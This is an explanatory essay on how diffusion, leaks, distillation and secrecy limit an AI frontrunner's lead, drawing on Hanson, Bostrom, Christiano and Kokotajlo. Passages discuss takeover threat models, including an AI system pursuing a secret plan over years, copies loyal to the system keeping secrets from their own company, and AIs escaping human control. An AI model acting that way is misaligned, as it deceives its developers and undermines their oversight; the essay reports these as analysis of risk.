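# How the spread of knowledge narrows a technological leader's lead: imitation, weak intellectual property and leaks

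## How a technological leader loses its lead to rivals who learn from it

A firm or country that leads in a technology rarely keeps all of its advantage. Competitors take its products apart, hire its engineers, read its papers and sometimes steal its files, and what they learn spares them some of the work the leader had to do. The spread of knowledge by any route is called diffusion, and the part that the owner did not intend is called leakage. The speed of diffusion matters in debates about advanced AI because it affects whether one project, the frontrunner, could get so far ahead that no follower could restrain it.

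A case from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to say how long a lead lasts. On June 9, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, for general use. Just over five weeks later, on July 16, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot conceded that the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall, but reported that it beat the other models in its tests. Moonshot also promised to let anyone download K3's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which allow anyone who has them to run it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead "gone". Until then, US companies and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to twelve months.

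Five weeks understates how far behind the follower was, though. Anthropic had already given a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations in April. The capability therefore existed at least two and a half months before K3 appeared, and probably longer, since a company has a model before it shows it to anyone. At the end of July Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), still estimated that China was six to eight months behind.

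### Why knowledge is hard to keep

A machine or a trained engineer can work in only one factory at a time, but any number of people can use an idea at once. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the economist Paul Romer describes goods like machines as rival and goods like ideas as non-rival. When a competing laboratory learns a better way to train models, the inventor can still use the method but is no longer the only one to have it. For a frontrunner, that exclusivity may be most of what the method was worth.

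An idea is harder to protect than a machine, for reasons Kenneth Arrow (1962) set out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Suppose someone owns valuable information and has no legal protection for it. Selling it is difficult because the first buyer can reproduce it at almost no cost and so end the monopoly. Buyers also cannot judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. The owner can instead keep the information secret and use it in production, but Arrow argued that productive use is "bound to reveal it, at least in part".

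Legal protection helps only up to a point, because it is hard to say where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. Arrow gives the example of a metal found to resist high heat. A second inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals has profited from the discovery without copying it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that copying an idea and putting it to work still take time and effort, so its originator may enjoy a short monopoly even if the idea is public and unpatented. Firms do original research partly to keep their staff skilled enough to follow what others are doing. Without such staff, a follower could have access to every paper in the field and learn little from them.

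### The routes by which it spreads

Knowledge spreads most openly through publication. In its launch post for K3, Moonshot names the main changes to the model's design, including a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention. It attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over the previous generation to these changes and to better data and training recipes. The company also promised a technical report with the details. American laboratories can read it as easily as Chinese ones, so knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. Allowing publication helps employers recruit, since, as Bostrom notes, researchers prefer to work where they can publish and so build a reputation with future employers.

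Those researchers also change jobs. An engineer who spends two years learning which training runs fail and then joins a competitor will not repeat those failures there, even without bringing any documents. Arrow listed the movement of staff between firms as one way information spreads, and Bostrom also mentions interns.

A product can also reveal something about how it works to anyone who examines it, and how much it reveals depends on the form in which its owner releases it. For the first eleven days after K3's launch, outsiders could only send the model requests and read its answers. They could not yet inspect it, modify it or run it themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On July 27 Moonshot posted the weights, which made K3 an open-weight model and let outsiders do all three. Fable 5 is a closed model, so a competitor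 who wants to study it has to work from its answers.

Those answers can also serve as training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. McGuire says the leading American laboratories all do this with their own models to make small versions of large ones. A rival can attempt it from outside by sending the teacher hundreds of thousands or millions of queries. The White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 partly on data that it obtained illicitly from American laboratories. To guard against distillation, Anthropic has Fable 5 redirect any request that looks like part of a distillation campaign to a weaker model, as it does with requests about hacking.

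Rivals can also steal knowledge. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, passed secrets of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. In a piece published by the Hoover Institution, a Los Alamos veteran guessed that leaks by Fuchs and others had sped up Soviet research by "maybe" three years or "maybe" twenty. A thief who wanted an AI model would try to copy the file that holds its weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at four bits each its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

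Finally, a rival can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible and that a large enough effort to build one could succeed. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found. Physics Today, which tells their story, also reports that a group of former Manhattan Project scientists believed there was "no secret to be kept", since Soviet physicists could discover the same facts for themselves. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that spies saved Moscow as much as twenty years. It fits better with the low end of the veteran's range, which would mean that espionage sped up a project that would have succeeded anyway.

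### Ideas, artefacts and know-how

Depending on the route, a rival may acquire an idea, a finished artefact or tacit knowledge. An idea is a method or finding that someone can write down. A finished artefact might be a set of model weights. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people gain from practice and that documents do not fully convey.

An idea is the most versatile of these, since a follower can apply it to every model it builds from then on, although it still needs its own staff, data and computing power ("compute") to build them. Companies therefore guard the methods they think matter most. An unpublished method that makes training or running a model better or cheaper is called an algorithmic secret.

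Weights are nearly the reverse, because whoever obtains them has the leader's capability at once, without needing to understand how the leader produced it. But they don't show how to build the next model, so the copy becomes outdated as the leader advances. Running them can also take a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends serving K3 on clusters of 64 or more specialised chips, and a thief without such a cluster would have gained rather little from the file. Distillation yields less than the weights do, because the student model picks up some of the teacher's behaviour but neither its parameters nor the whole process that made it.

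Tacit knowledge spreads the most slowly, and it moves mostly with the people who have it. Anyone can learn from K3's launch post that its designers divided much of the network into 896 specialised parts, or experts, of which only 16 are active at a time. The post also mentions that routing work to the right experts and keeping training stable become serious problems at this degree of sparsity, and it names the techniques the team used. A competitor who reads it knows what to try, but not what a run looks like shortly before it goes wrong, or which of the published settings the team chose with care and which it used only because they were at hand.

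### Leads in time and leads in capability

People who argue about the size of a lead often mean different things. A lead in time is usually the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. It can also be the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Where copying is faster than discovery, the catch-up time is shorter than the calendar lag.

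A lead in capability is how much more the leader's technology can do today. It may vary from task to task. In Moonshot's own results, K3 outscored Fable 5 on a test of command-line work but scored almost ten points lower on an exam of expert-level questions.

The lead in time can shrink while the lead in capability grows. As a simplification, suppose capability is a single number that doubles every *D* months, and the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*. With a lag of twelve months and a doubling every twelve months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If capability starts doubling every two months and the follower cuts its lag to six months, the lead in time halves, but the lead in capability grows to a factor of eight because six months now contain three doublings. When a field slows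 down, the lead in capability can shrink even if the lag stays the same. With a lag of twelve months and a doubling every two years, the leader is only about 40 percent more capable.

A frontrunner whose lead shrinks from a year to six months has not necessarily become weaker relative to its followers. That also depends on how fast the frontier is moving.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which summarizes his chapter on the subject in the book *Superintelligence*, defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had just survived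 losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany and would hardly have collapsed over the loss of a few cities.

Superior technology is not enough by itself to give anyone a decisive advantage. Grace observes that the copies of an AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, if many different parties controlled them. Control usually spreads in this way when an inventor sells or licenses an invention.

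If one project keeps its system to itself, the importance of its lead depends on how long the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI takes. A frontrunner that is six months ahead will finish a transition lasting weeks before any other project starts it. If the transition takes twenty years, several projects will go through it at the same time despite a six-month lead, and none of them may ever get far enough ahead to dominate. Leaks that shorten the lead make it more likely that several projects will go through the transition together.

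The spread of knowledge guards against domination by one project, but it also shortens that project's lead and so leaves it less time for safety work, a drawback Bostrom raises in the article on openness. Suppose an AI system is finished but needs six more months of work to be safe to use. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still be first, while one with a competitor five weeks behind would lose first place, perhaps to someone less careful.

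People disagree about how strongly diffusion limits the frontrunner, and most of the arguments support one of three positions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, holds that new technologies normally spread worldwide, so the larger effort outside a small group with a head start will overtake it unless the group's technological advantage is enormous. A second position is that a leader who keeps its secrets and gets far enough ahead can escape imitation, because followers can no longer understand or use what it is doing. The third is that knowledge does spread, but the lead belongs to whoever holds what no one can copy, above all computing power.

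## The case that shared knowledge keeps rivals close

Much of the argument that the spread of knowledge holds a frontrunner back comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He made it in late 2008 in an exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is the debaters' word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

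Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to matter enormously and thought it more likely than not to arrive within a century. They disagreed about whether one system could leave everyone else behind. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

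### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes the help runs in a circle, as when computers help engineers design the chips that go into better computers. UberTool has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another, and it plans to spend millions improving each with the help of the others. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Bursts of mutual improvement happen, but they usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

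The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it demonstrated them, along with video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Few people had understood so early what computers would be good for. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

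Engelbart's case is weak evidence about secrecy. He showed his best work to a thousand potential imitators, so he never tried UberTool's strategy, and he failed for lack of money, not because rivals copied him. His story does suggest that a head start with the right idea doesn't necessarily lead to faster and faster progress. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better tools for his team did little to improve the chips or the brains the work depended on.

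### What decides how far the best outruns the rest

A few days into the debate, Hanson asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and to consider how much better the best product would be than the second best or the average. If the gap is large, the losers have reason to fear that this round of competition will be their last. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect the size of the gap, several of which concern how knowledge spreads.

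Information leaks narrow the gap between competitors, because the more competitors learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best one. Shared standards make the leaks more useful. Drawings of a better mower blade, for example, help a rival most if the blade fits its own mower, and provide little more than a hint if every firm has designed its machine from scratch.

Interdependence works through trade. When firms buy inputs from each other, a firm that sells more also buys more, so some of its gains go to its suppliers. Legal barriers can widen the gap between competitors by preventing them from sharing standards, information or inputs. A rule that keeps research secret from foreigners would have this effect, as would a ban on selling them components.

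Other items on the list have less to do with diffusion but can outweigh it. The gap between competitors grows when past wins make the next win easier, and when competitors work for a long time before anyone compares the results. It also grows when the design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, because one crucial choice can quickly put a firm far ahead. Thousands of small refinements may take a rival years to copy, but they also took the leader years to make, and other firms were making their own in the meantime.

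Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some, including how quickly a competitor can use its own output in further work. The two men disagreed about how much each factor would matter in AI, and most of all about shared standards. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programs of the time exchanged almost nothing they had learned. Two systems that each form a concept of an apple store it in different internal languages, and translation is even harder if their designs also differ. An improvement would therefore tend to stay in the system that made it. Hanson replied that new technologies always begin with a confusion of styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, but that standards then settle and those who stick with odd ones end up on the margins.

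Later developments have supported Hanson more on this point. Yudkowsky was right that the internal contents of one model do not simply transfer to another, but rivals have found other ways to learn from each other. Developers now publish design changes that others can adopt, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Distillation also avoids the translation problem, because the student model learns from the teacher's answers, which are in ordinary language whatever the internal design of either model.

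Competitors can also narrow the gap on purpose. Hanson suggested that AI projects might agree to share information or buy shares in each other, so that the losers would own part of the winner. His model was the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who lend to the great powers before the First World War. A player whose country faces an attack can fight, but may do better to buy control of the attacker. Hanson named distrust as the main reason such deals might fail.

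### Earlier transitions

Hanson's historical evidence that leaks matter goes back to the origin of complex life. In a post from June 2008, *History of Transition Inequality*, he compared how much the first to adopt a new way of growing had gained over everyone else:

- **Multicellular life.** A lineage that was probably tiny at first came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth.
- **Humans.** At most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone now alive, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones.
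- **Farming.** In Europe, Africa and Bali, incoming farmers contributed about 20 to 50 percent of the later population. The rest descended from locals, who learned the newcomers' techniques fast enough to survive.
- **Industry.** Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them, and put their relative gain at less than a factor of 2.5.

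The next day, Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) gave three reasons for the decline. An "outside view" forecasts from the statistics of similar past cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. One of the three reasons is that each new way of growing has doubled the economy in fewer generations than the last, so the first movers have fewer generations to outbreed everyone else before others learn to grow the same way.

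His second reason concerns diffusion. Where lineages cannot share information, a useful innovation, such as a gene for a better brain, spreads only when those who have it displace those who do not. But a better way to plant grain can spread by imitation, so those who copy it survive.

Competitors that depend on one another find it harder to displace each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, not an AI in a basement taking over the world.

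The pattern is suggestive, but counting descendants is an odd way to measure domination. A reader commenting on *History of Transition Inequality* objected that inequality of power is what matters. Hanson conceded that Western Europe had gained more in economic output than in descendants. Its states also used their advantages to rule much of the world for generations.

The conquest of the Americas is an awkward case for the same reason. One of Grace's readers offered it as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred Spaniards defeated empires of millions, first under Cortés and then under Pizarro. Others answered that disease and local allies helped the Spaniards. Even so, the Aztecs and Incas had no time to learn to make steel or breed horses, and leaks protect a follower only if it can learn before the leader attacks.

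It is also unclear whether knowledge of AI spreads as easily as knowledge of farming did, since anyone could watch a farmer sow a field. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* argued that farming and industrial techniques are easy to reverse-engineer, whereas an AI company can keep its code on its own server and make copying very hard. Distillation and staff moving between companies weaken this objection but do not fully answer it.

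Hanson's own growth forecast raises a further difficulty. He expected the next transition to cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. A leader that stayed six months ahead would be 64 times as capable as its follower if capability doubled every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubled every week. Hanson avoids this result by assuming that the first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time, so that imitation speeds up with the economy. That may hold for copying software, which AI could speed up, but it is less plausible for a follower that has to build a computing cluster before it can use what it has copied.

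### One project against the world

Hanson restated the objection more sharply in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that a project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources cannot take over the world unless it grows faster than the world does. To grow faster it has to innovate faster, and everyone else is already innovating as well as they can. Better software makes it easier to write better software both inside and outside the project, so the feedback gives the project no special advantage.

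Hanson also doubted that intelligence was a single thing that could be improved. In his account, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate components. He thought a project would need better versions of thousands of these components to become much better at innovation in general, and that this was far beyond projects of the size that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets.

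Secrecy does not solve the project's problem, because a firm that hides an improvement to stop others from building on it gives up the money it could have earned by selling access and spent on its next improvement. Hanson made a related point in a 1999 essay, parts of which he reposted during the debate with Yudkowsky. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups trading with everyone else do too, and they stay far ahead.

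An AI company gives up less by keeping its advances secret than UberTool does. A toolmaker that sells its best tool lets the buyer take it apart. Anthropic sells the answers of Claude Fable 5 but keeps the weights and training methods to itself, so it earns revenue from an advance without publishing it.

The claim that no project can out-innovate the world also depends on how much AI design advances through a few large insights rather than many small ones. In the debate, Hanson distinguished a system's content, its many small and separable features, from its architecture, the few choices that everything else depends on. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content that developers share, the whole industry may grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. To break away, one project would need many powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Hanson calculated that twenty such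 insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply its power by about a million, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough.

He had seen no sign of such insights. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. But those nine years ended around 1994, before the field's main advances, so his experience is not the best evidence of how large advances can be.

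Hanson did allow for one way a small group could jump ahead. He thought scientists might one day make working software copies of human brains, which he calls ems. An almost-working copy is not much use, so the group that supplied the last missing piece could go from nothing to a vast, cheap workforce. Hanson wrote that this group could gain enormous wealth if computers were by then far cheaper than human wages. His confidence about other kinds of AI therefore depends on an almost-finished system already being useful, and on many people having one.

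### Christiano's version

Paul Christiano has defended that assumption more fully than Hanson did. In Grace's reading group in 2014, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Multiplying a billion dollars' worth of effort by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, still only about an eighth of annual world output at the time, which was roughly $80 trillion. Christiano thought a jump of this size was conceivable but unlikely.

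One reader objected that a project would not need to outproduce everyone, only to overpower the main armies, and that it might steal what it could not make. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than the company was to steal from the rest of the world and get away with it.

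He took a sudden change in the value of different resources more seriously. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became most of what mattered in the economy, a company that had held 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent, without having become more productive. This could happen only if the change were fast and most people failed to foresee it, since otherwise investors and governments would buy up that capacity beforehand.

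The gain a project needs also shrinks as its budget grows. A team with $100 billion would need a 100-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion, and leading AI companies now have budgets far above the $1 billion in Christiano's example.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) turned this into a general argument for gradual change. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first. That version will already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better version would. Whoever then builds the better version will face rivals who have nearly the same thing.

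Christiano gave a way to test this claim. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his later debate with Yudkowsky, reports his prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That means four years of growth averaging about 19 percent a year before any year of 100 percent growth. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

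"Gradual" here describes the order of events, which may still come soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. He could hold this view and still think that no single company will leave the others behind, since AIs belonging to many companies could also escape human control. But followers would have much less time to copy anything if the transition took only months.

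### Using public results and withholding one's own

Hanson and Christiano both compare what one project can do with what the rest of the world can do. That comparison is fair only if the project cannot use the world's results, but a secretive leader can read every published paper, download every open-weight model and add its own unpublished discoveries. Its rivals have the public results but not the leader's discoveries, so the leader stays in front even if it contributes only a small part of all progress.

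Yudkowsky raised this possibility in a comment during the debate. He wrote that with some technologies nobody comes to dominate even if nobody shares, while with others sharing prevents domination. He thought AI was worse than either, because one participant might take over despite earlier sharing. It might make a single discovery that was big enough, or it might leave the arrangement and gather "private advantages while monitoring open progress". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has since modelled how such advantages might grow.

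Secrecy limits how much a leader can gain from public work. It makes it harder to recruit the researchers the leader needs to follow that work. If the leader's design drifts far from the common one, public improvements will also be harder to use, so Hanson's point about odd standards applies to a leader that hoards its methods. And if every serious project withholds its best methods, little published work may be worth monitoring. Most of it will come from followers, and the leader will already know some of it.

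Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point in an AI system's development after which the system itself does most of the work of improving it. Grace also observed that before this point, most of the system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. This counts against a leader that hoards its knowledge, because its rivals draw on the same public progress.

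Leaks limit how large a lead a project can build by keeping its discoveries secret. Suppose public research doubles every project's productivity each year, and the leader's secret work raises its own by another 10 percent. If nothing leaks, the leader is 1.6 times as productive as its rivals after five years and 2.6 times after ten. The lead levels off at 10 percent if every secret leaks after one year, and at 33 percent if secrets last three years.

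So a leader can stay ahead without out-innovating the world, but dominating the world is much harder. If the leader's advantage grew by 10 percent a year, it would take 97 years to reach the 10,000-fold advantage in Christiano's example. To reach it in ten years, the leader's private work would have to multiply its productivity by about 2.5 every year, on top of any gains from public knowledge, and none of that work could leak. In this example, that is more than the rest of the world adds in public, so Hanson's condition applies again. At the same pace, a project that began with $100 billion and needed only a 100-fold advantage would reach it in five years.

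One such year is plausible. Moonshot reported an efficiency gain of about that size for Kimi K3, though that was a gain in a model's efficiency, not in productivity across an economy. Five or ten such years in a row, with no rival finding or copying any of the advances, are much less plausible as long as people do the research. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would do the research instead, and would finish before anyone had time to copy its advances.

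## The case that a secretive leader can pull ahead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known argument that a frontrunner could escape its imitators. Its chapter on decisive strategic advantage first grants much of Hanson's point that followers catch up more easily when they can copy the leader's ideas, especially where intellectual property is weakly protected. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leader while sheltering those behind. Governments may also tax a successful leader, break it up or take it over.

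But a cyclist who drops too far back loses that shelter, and Bostrom thinks a follower in technology can also fall too far behind to benefit from the leader's work. It may no longer understand what the leader is doing. The leader may also have moved to a new kind of system, so that its later improvements don't work on the follower's older kind. And a leader with a large enough advantage might stop its own leaks or sabotage rival projects. If this is right, imitation holds a leader back most while its lead is modest, and pulling away becomes easier after that.

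The book offers little evidence for this. Its example is that consumer products tend to spread more slowly in developing countries, but that may be because people there have less money to spend on them.

### How far ahead past leaders were

Leads were once very long. By Bostrom's account, China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after the Chinese. For modern times he lists six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important:

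| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
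| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The gaps are rough because they depend on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953, about nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test. Bostrom gives a gap of 36 months because he counts to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got most of its power from fusion. He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects.

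The list is weaker evidence about secrecy. In half of the races, the second country succeeded within four months of the first, which is too soon to have copied its success, and both had been working towards the same goal for years. The fission bomb is a better test, since Soviet spies were inside the American project and the Soviet Union still took four years to catch up. Resources also mattered. China did not put a person into space until 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union, when the basic methods were hardly secret.

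Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison for AI, because they need no new factories. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Cryptographers working for British intelligence knew two of its main ideas by the early 1970s. They kept the ideas secret, but lost their lead when academics discovered them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

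Surveillance and globalisation may shorten such gaps, but Bostrom doubts that the gaps will disappear. Some projects will have better staff or better luck, and a follower that sees a rival's approach working may need many months to switch to it. One of Grace's readers asked why a follower with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's hardware. Both delays seem real, but neither is likely to last for years.

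### When a gap becomes decisive

Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a takeoff. The historical gaps between leaders and followers are shorter than a slow takeoff of years or decades, but longer than a fast one of hours, days or weeks. The leader would therefore probably go through a fast takeoff alone.

A leader could still dominate in the intermediate case, where a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before the next project. The two takeoffs overlap for half a year, but progress may speed up toward the end. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover to self-improvement, and only three more to reach an AI far beyond human ability. The leader gets there in month twelve. Its follower does not reach the crossover until month fifteen, by which time the leader could have disabled it. Bostrom compares the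 projects to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, whose gap widens when the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

This result depends on the lead being longer than the final stage. If leaks had cut the lead to two months, the follower would have reached the crossover in month eleven, a month before the leader finished. A follower that stole the leader's system in month nine would have reached the crossover at the same time as the leader. A leader in this position therefore has most to lose from a leak shortly before or after the crossover.

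### A project whose parts do not leak

Bostrom also argues that an AI system could grow without leaking more. As organisations grow, they become harder to coordinate, their staff have interests that differ from the employer's, and more people know their secrets. Bostrom expects these problems to limit an AI project for as long as people run it. But the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. They would not resent their employer, accept a bribe or leave for a competitor, so the system could more easily pursue a secret plan over many years.

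Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 10 percent if ten people know the secret and about 63 percent if a hundred do. A project that relies on people therefore faces a greater risk as it grows. If copies of an AI do the additional work and never leak, the project can become ten times larger while only ten people know its secrets.

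Bostrom is describing what such a system could be like, and real AI agents may not be this loyal. The copies would probably also share weaknesses, so a trick that made one of them reveal a secret might work on all of them. In a note, Bostrom concedes that an early self-improving AI could be especially easy to steal, since it is software that a thief could carry away on a portable drive. The thief would then have the whole workforce, rather than only what one defecting engineer knows.

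Parts that are loyal to the system may not be loyal to the company that built it, so a project of this kind might keep secrets from its owners as well as its rivals. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. In effect, about ten minds would make almost every important decision. He added that nobody can yet decide what those minds will value, because nobody has worked out how to give AI the goals its developers intend.

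### Whether rivals could use what leaked

A leak helps a follower only if the follower can use what it learns. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs can share few improvements. If he was right, a leader would have some protection even after a leak. He added that cheaper computing would make sharing rarer still, because repeating the learning from raw data would be easier than translating what another system had learned.

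He made an exception for major insights, such as a new general algorithm for a task that many AIs perform. But only an AI that understood the theory of its own design could adopt such an algorithm unaided. He thought an AI this sophisticated would already have begun to improve itself rapidly, so the leader might be far ahead before the other AIs could trade such insights.

The prediction has failed on the sharing of methods, partly because the variety of designs that he had in mind has largely disappeared. Most laboratories now build on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017, for text, images and speech, so a better way to train transformers can help nearly everyone who hears of it. AIs also do not need to exchange improvements themselves, because engineers can read about a method and adapt it to their own systems.

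It has held up better for what a trained model contains. Researchers can connect a language model to a vision model, reuse one network's internal representations in another, and sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. But averaging generally requires that both models started from the same partly trained network, so two laboratories that trained large models separately usually can't combine them this way.

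A leader today gets little protection from having an unusual design. If its models resemble everyone else's, a rival may be able to use a leaked method in its next training run, so the leader has to keep the method secret.

### A model of hoarding

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) asked whether a leader could pull ahead even if change is gradual, as Christiano expects. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

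His model quantifies the idea that a secretive leader can combine its own discoveries with those that others publish. Projects discover innovations and either publish them or keep them secret. All projects can use the published ones, so the project with the most secret innovations always has the most available to it.

Suppose there are ten projects and no two of them ever discover the same thing. The leader makes 11 innovations a month and each of the others makes 10, so the leader produces about 11 percent of the total. If every project publishes half of what it finds, then after 24 months the leader has kept 132 innovations secret and each follower has kept 120. All ten can also use the 1,212 published ones. The leader is therefore 12 innovations ahead, but it gains 56 a month, mostly from other projects' publications, so its lead is worth about six days of progress.

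If nobody publishes anything, the leader has 264 innovations and each follower has 240. The lead is now 24 innovations, or about 2.2 months of the leader's work. The table adds two variations, one in which the followers publish everything and the leader nothing, and one in which the leader has twice a follower's output.

| After 24 months | Leader's innovations | Each follower's innovations | Lead in innovations | Lead in months of the leader's progress |
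|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every project publishes half | 1,344 | 1,332 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Nobody publishes | 264 | 240 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Only the leader hoards | 2,424 | 2,160 | 264 | 2.6 |
| Nobody publishes and the leader makes 20 a month | 480 | 240 | 240 | 12 |

Secrecy lengthens the lead, as Kokotajlo said it would. But when every project is secretive, the leader ends up with about a fifth as many innovations as it would if every project published half of its own. When projects are nearly equal, even a project that is alone in keeping its innovations secret leads by less than three months after two years. The assumption that no two projects find the same thing also overstates the leader's advantage, since rivals who work on similar systems often discover the same improvements.

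The model shows the direction of the effect, but its size depends on factors the simple version leaves out. One is unequal resources, which in the last row turn a lead of two months into a lead of a year. Another is feedback. Kokotajlo expected a project with more innovations to innovate faster, so the gap would soon grow much larger. He withdrew this part of the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) in 2021, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The lead in time can shrink as general progress speeds up, even while the lead in ideas grows.

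He still saw several ways for a leader to extend its lead. It can lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market. Its reputation attracts talented people and investors, and its users may supply it with data. He also guessed that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. That is nearly three times the leader's share in the example with almost equal projects.

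A project that hoards its technology also has to keep its secrets and fund itself. Kokotajlo argued that speeding up research 10 to 100 times would not make leaks and spying that much more frequent, since the same kinds of people would still be working in the same kinds of institutions. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project. But he later told Rodriguez that security experts at major AI laboratories believe the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those laboratories.

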